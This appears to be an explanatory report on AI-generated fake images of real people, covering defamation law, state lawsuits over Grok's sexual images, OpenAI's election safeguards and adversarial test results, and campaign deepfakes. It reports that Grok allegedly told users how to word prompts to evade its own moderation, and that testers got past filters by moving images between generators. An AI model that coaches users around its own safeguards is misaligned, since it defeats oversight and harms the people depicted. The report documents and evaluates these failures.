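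Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", comparable to what R-rated films show. That standard covers only imaginary people, so it does not justify such images of real actresses.

### Who is liable for a fake

A damaging fake can involve the person who wrote the prompt, the people who reposted the picture, the company that built the generator and the platform that displayed it. In the United States, the traditional remedy for a damaged reputation is a defamation suit, which requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have also had to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967. Lawyers call this standard "actual malice",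 though it does not require spite. Carelessness is not enough, because the speaker must at least have had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway.

A person who asks Grok for a picture of a senator taking a bribe knows the scene is invented. If he presents it as real, the senator has a good case against him, provided she can identify him. Someone who reposts the picture sincerely believing it is real is usually not liable. A case against the company is harder to make, because normally nobody there looks at a picture before Grok posts it, and a model has no beliefs about what is true. The company can less easily plead ignorance if it leaves the picture up after the senator has complained.

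US law also protects parody. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a mock advertisement in which he appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the Supreme Court held that a public figure could not recover damages for the distress such a piece caused. The image of a pregnant Harris is protected for the same reason.

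A believable picture without a caption is a hard case because it contains no sentence that could be true or false. One view is that a photorealistic image, unlike a cartoon, implies that the event happened in front of a camera. The opposing view is that an image alone makes no factual claim, because people now know such pictures may be fake. Courts would look at the context, including the account that posted the picture, the accompanying text and how plausible the scene was. But copies often lose that context, as happened with Eliot Higgins's AI pictures of Trump being arrested.

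Platforms can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Lawyers dispute whether it protects a company whose own model made the picture. Those who think it does argue that the user supplied the idea and often the photograph, while others argue that the model produced the finished image and, on X, a company account published it.

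Defamation law is poorly suited to sexual fakes, which humiliate people even when everyone knows they are false, so victims turn to other claims, such as invasion of privacy. Asato is suing SpaceX in Britain over sexualised images of her that Grok users generated. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), the company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. That argument would be strong against a claim that the pictures had misled people about her, but it is weaker against a complaint about sexual use of her likeness, which does not depend on anyone being fooled.

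### The Virginia and Oregon suits

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's sexual images. They filed separate but similar consumer protection cases in their own courts against SpaceX, X Corp. and other Musk companies. The states allege that the companies misled customers about the safety of X and Grok while failing to install adequate safeguards. They do not have to prove that any picture made a false statement about the person in it. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that millions of Virginians with X accounts had received "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe".

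Virginia also alleges in its complaint that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that they promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Jones wrote, as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The state's investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent and say the bot advised users which words to avoid so as not to trigger it. Virginia describes the January restriction to subscribers as a way to profit from the images rather than stop them.

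The same day, X's safety team posted a statement that did not directly address the lawsuits, Claims Journal reported. The team said X had acted to block such prompts and had worked with law enforcement. It blamed the people who made the material, saying they had knowingly broken X's rules and worked hard to get past its safeguards. SpaceX is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

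The company blames users, and some of them surely worked hard to get around the filters. But that does not explain the January wave, when users got what they wanted by asking in a public reply, or the Reuters test, in which reporters said the subjects had not consented. If Virginia can prove that Grok showed people how to evade its own moderation, the company's defence will be even weaker.

The states' claims remain allegations. They want damages, penalties and court orders requiring the company to stop breaking their laws. Even a complete victory would do little for a politician shown in a fake arrest photograph, because the complaints concern sexual images and the promises made about them. Several other state attorneys general have announced investigations, and more than a dozen people are suing SpaceX over sexual images that they say Grok made of them.

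## Fake images and company safeguards in the 2026 US midterms

The US midterms of 3 November 2026, for Congress and many state governorships, were the first in which anyone could use ChatGPT to make a lifelike picture of a named candidate. Google had also loosened its rules by then, and campaigns had become much less reluctant to use AI. OpenAI continued to allow these pictures, as it had since 2025, but added rules for the election.

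### OpenAI's election rules

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits customers from using its tools to interfere with an election, discourage voting or deceive anyone about the origin of AI content. It also prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing.

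OpenAI can see how much an account produces, so it can enforce a rule about scale more easily than one about intent. But a volunteer who makes a single fake of an opponent isn't clearly producing images at scale, even though that fake can reach millions of people once others copy it.

On 20 October, two weeks before the election, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now answered requests for images "depicting election interference or that may discourage voting" with cartoon-like illustrations instead of photorealistic pictures. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an imagined scene for evidence, while leaving room for social commentary. The narrow rule covers a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box but apparently not one of a candidate drunk at a party.

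### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and followed it with Images 2.5 before the election. It warned that without safeguards, the greater realism of both models could allow more convincing political deepfakes. ChatGPT checks both requests and finished images, as it did with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 shows how much depends on these checks. OpenAI tried 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and the generator made 685 of them (22%), according to a grading model that judged each picture ten times. The checks caught 658 and missed 27, which is 0.9% of all prompts or 3.9% of the forbidden images. A slower "thinking" mode more often turned a harmful request into a harmless picture, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules. The checks missed a larger share of those (12.5%), so the failure rate over all attempts was about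 the same, at 0.8%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results by subject for Images 2.0 and the two Images 2.5 models, Flare and Sunburst. The prompts were again adversarial, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

| Subject | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Political | 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
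| Political | 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |
| Other | 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The three political failure rates match one, two and three images out of 282 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them, but a test with so few failures was very unlikely to detect one. The political category may also leave out many of the fakes that worry candidates most, because OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters.

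### What outside testers found

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard usually counts an image as a failure if it could help to spread a false story, as it did in a 2024 test using 20 prompts from its database of provably false stories. In that test, Grok made 16 such images, Midjourney made 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 made 2, or 10%. The increase from 10% to 80% fits OpenAI's change of policy, since DALL·E 3 was supposed to block all public figures, but the two tests covered different stories.

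In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six image generators, focusing on scenes of election fraud and forged documents. All six made fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The Center repeated its prompts in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026).

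That company was OpenAI. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT offered to put a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark on a fake Homeland Security memo and refused to remove it, while a faster version removed it on request. In October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower version refused to produce it at all. ChatGPT also consistently answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons.

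Safeguards got weaker in two other generators. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them. The other three changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The title "More Willing than Ever" therefore fits only two of the six generators.

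Some of the safeguards were easy to undo. When the testers asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator Runway showed ordinary mail instead. They uploaded that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots at their request. Grok told the testers that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Chatbots are often wrong about their own rules, but xAI's written policy doesn't mention elections either.

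A year earlier, Columbia University's Tow Center had tested whether six image and video generators would show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, though neither produced a good likeness of Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York. ChatGPT depicted about half, Columbia Journalism Review reported in October 2025. Gemini had been among the strictest until a new release that month allowed realistic images of people including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift. OpenAI's video app Sora depicted only people who had agreed to be shown.

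ChatGPT's result is puzzling because OpenAI's policy allowed images of every adult public figure who had not opted out. Either several of the fifteen had opted out, or a filter reacted to the combination of a famous name and a protest. A protest is also a mild test, since many people would call a picture of Kamala Harris at a demonstration harmless. Refusing to make one could be a success or an over-refusal, depending on the rule.

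### How 0.35% and 80% can both be true

NewsGuard and OpenAI's grader would apply different tests if ChatGPT made a user a fake photograph of a candidate asleep at a veterans' memorial. NewsGuard would count a failure if the picture supported a false story about the candidate. OpenAI's grader would count one only if the picture broke OpenAI's rules, which let users put adult public figures in invented scenes. OpenAI aims to prevent "fabricated or compromising" depictions, but every generated picture of a real person is fabricated in some sense, so the grader has to decide which ones are bad enough to break the rules.

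About 90% of OpenAI's political prompts, or roughly 255 of 282, produced an image that the grader labeled safe. The generator probably turned some harmful requests into harmless images, but other images may be exactly the kind that NewsGuard counts. OpenAI has not published the images or said how many were of each kind.

The prompts also differed. NewsGuard focused on false claims about candidates, while OpenAI's political set may have included few of them. But chance cannot explain the gap. Even if NewsGuard again used only 20 prompts, a result of 16 would be consistent with a true rate between about 60% and 90%, far above 0.35%.

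NewsGuard's figure is more useful to a candidate than OpenAI's because it comes closer to measuring whether an opponent can get a damaging picture by asking for one. OpenAI's figure measures how well the company enforces its own rules, and neither figure measures how often people try to get such pictures.

### Provenance marks and their limits

OpenAI adds two marks to its images to show where they came from. One is metadata in the C2PA format, a cryptographically signed record attached to the file. It can hold detailed information, but a screenshot normally doesn't include it. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that carries less information but can survive a screenshot. OpenAI has also previewed a public website that checks images for both.

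These marks help only if somebody checks for them. The Brennan Center showed its fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, and most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to put digital labels on AI images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots don't check for them.

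The marks can work well when someone checks for them. In June, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted what looked like a photograph of a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that Google's Gemini found that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. OpenAI's website would have recognised it as AI-made only if it also carried C2PA metadata, because the only SynthID watermarks the site looks for are OpenAI's. A picture with no mark may be a real photograph or come from a generator that adds none.

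### Campaigns' own fakes

On 18 August 2024 Trump posted several pictures on his social network, Truth Social, suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and added "I accept!" One was a drawing of Swift as Uncle Sam. Others were photorealistic AI images of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. The women were invented, so a block on generating famous faces would not have stopped these images. Swift had not endorsed anyone at the time. She endorsed Harris in September and mentioned the fake endorsement as a reason for making her choice public.

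By 2026 campaigns were using AI in paid ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found 220 AI-generated ads through 11 October, with $137 million behind them, mostly from Republicans, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). In early September the count had been 164 ads and about $80 million, one of the project's directors told Dale Leal for *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). AI ads accounted for less than 2% of the more than $10 billion spent on campaign ads. Most of the AI ads did not disclose their use of AI, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026).

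Wesleyan's total includes ads that use AI simply to replace actors or stock footage, not only deepfakes. One such ad, from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, is about a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to pay children in "Kathy Hochul's New York". Another Blakeman ad shows Governor Hochul herself at an upscale dinner and then outside a police precinct, where a man offers her crack. Most of the AI ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026).

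These fakes distort the truth to different degrees. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described a video that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March, in which an AI-generated Talarico recites posts he really wrote years earlier. The video was labeled "AI-generated." An ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, shows Talarico defacing a Bible while he recites a version of Genesis with six genders. Dale Leal noted that the script drew on real remarks, but that the AI notice appeared only after 20 seconds. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate Stacy Garrity used an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro that says he fast-tracked data centers right after receiving $5 million in contributions.

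Nearly all the prominent fakes are videos. The most deceptive still image may be a fabricated family photograph in a video ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. It shows him with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. A family portrait gives viewers no obvious reason for doubt, unlike a scene of a candidate drawing over Genesis in crayon. The group behind the ad disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud, and defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements". The disclosure alerts viewers to the AI-generated pictures but doesn't help them judge the ad's accusation.

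OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging would seem to cover many of these ads if the campaigns made them with its tools. But campaigns have little reason to say which image generator they used, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an ad broke a company's rules.

### Election deepfake laws

Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, ran deepfakes of Georgia senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments and did not disclose its use of AI, which Georgia law did not require. Solender reported that by October 2026 four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads, 27 more required some form of disclosure, and no federal law dealt specifically with AI in such ads.

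Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and a violation is a Class A misdemeanor. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, published six AI ads mocking Talarico in June, months before the ban would apply. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already have been done by then. The law as passed in 2019 also covered only videos, so it would not have applied to a still picture like Abbott's even within those 30 days.

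California went further in 2024. One new law banned materially deceptive election content in the months before a vote, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Harris's voice, sued, and X challenged the platform law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230's protection for platforms. By October Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed the laws, was posting AI videos that mocked JD Vance.

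A Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity. People who share a fake in good faith would not violate it. OpenAI supports the bill. It would probably face the same First Amendment objection as California's ban, because it also restricts political speech based on its content.

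### Whether fakes change beliefs or votes

Research on the 2024 elections gives little support to the fear that AI would decide them. Many of the viral fakes that PolitiFact examined were "cheap fakes", authentic material edited deceptively without AI. Prominent politicians also spread false claims without forgeries. Trump repeatedly said that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half, and judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

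These findings may not apply to 2026. According to a study Tuquero cites, campaigns were wary of generative AI in 2024 because they expected a bad reaction from the press and public, so researchers had few campaign deepfakes to examine. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen also disputes that such fakes were always cheap, telling Tuquero that falsehoods like those about Talarico would once have required "a full movie studio".

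Experiments measure persuasion more directly. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with made-up scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but written and audio versions deceived about the same share. In the Netherlands, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed people a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. Viewers thought less of him, but not of his party. The deepfake resembles Paxton's Bible ad, but participants saw it without the replies and competing ads they would see in a real campaign.

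So far the 2026 figures mostly measure exposure. Citizens for Sanity's AI ads about Talarico had roughly 1.4 million impressions, or appearances on a screen, on Facebook by 22 June. By 26 October NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, though EconoTimes noted that not all of them necessarily involved AI. Election results can't isolate the effect of AI ads, because candidates who faced them also faced ordinary attack ads making similar accusations. A better test would show randomly chosen voters the same accusation with and without the AI footage.

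People may also respond to a picture without caring much whether it is real. Michigan Public reported that after Hurricane Helene in 2024, a probable AI image of a crying child holding a puppy drew millions of views, even after people had questioned its origin. People can also dismiss real pictures as fake. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at her rally in Detroit. Finding no AI marks in the photograph would not have disproved his claim, because a fake from a generator that adds no marks would also have none.
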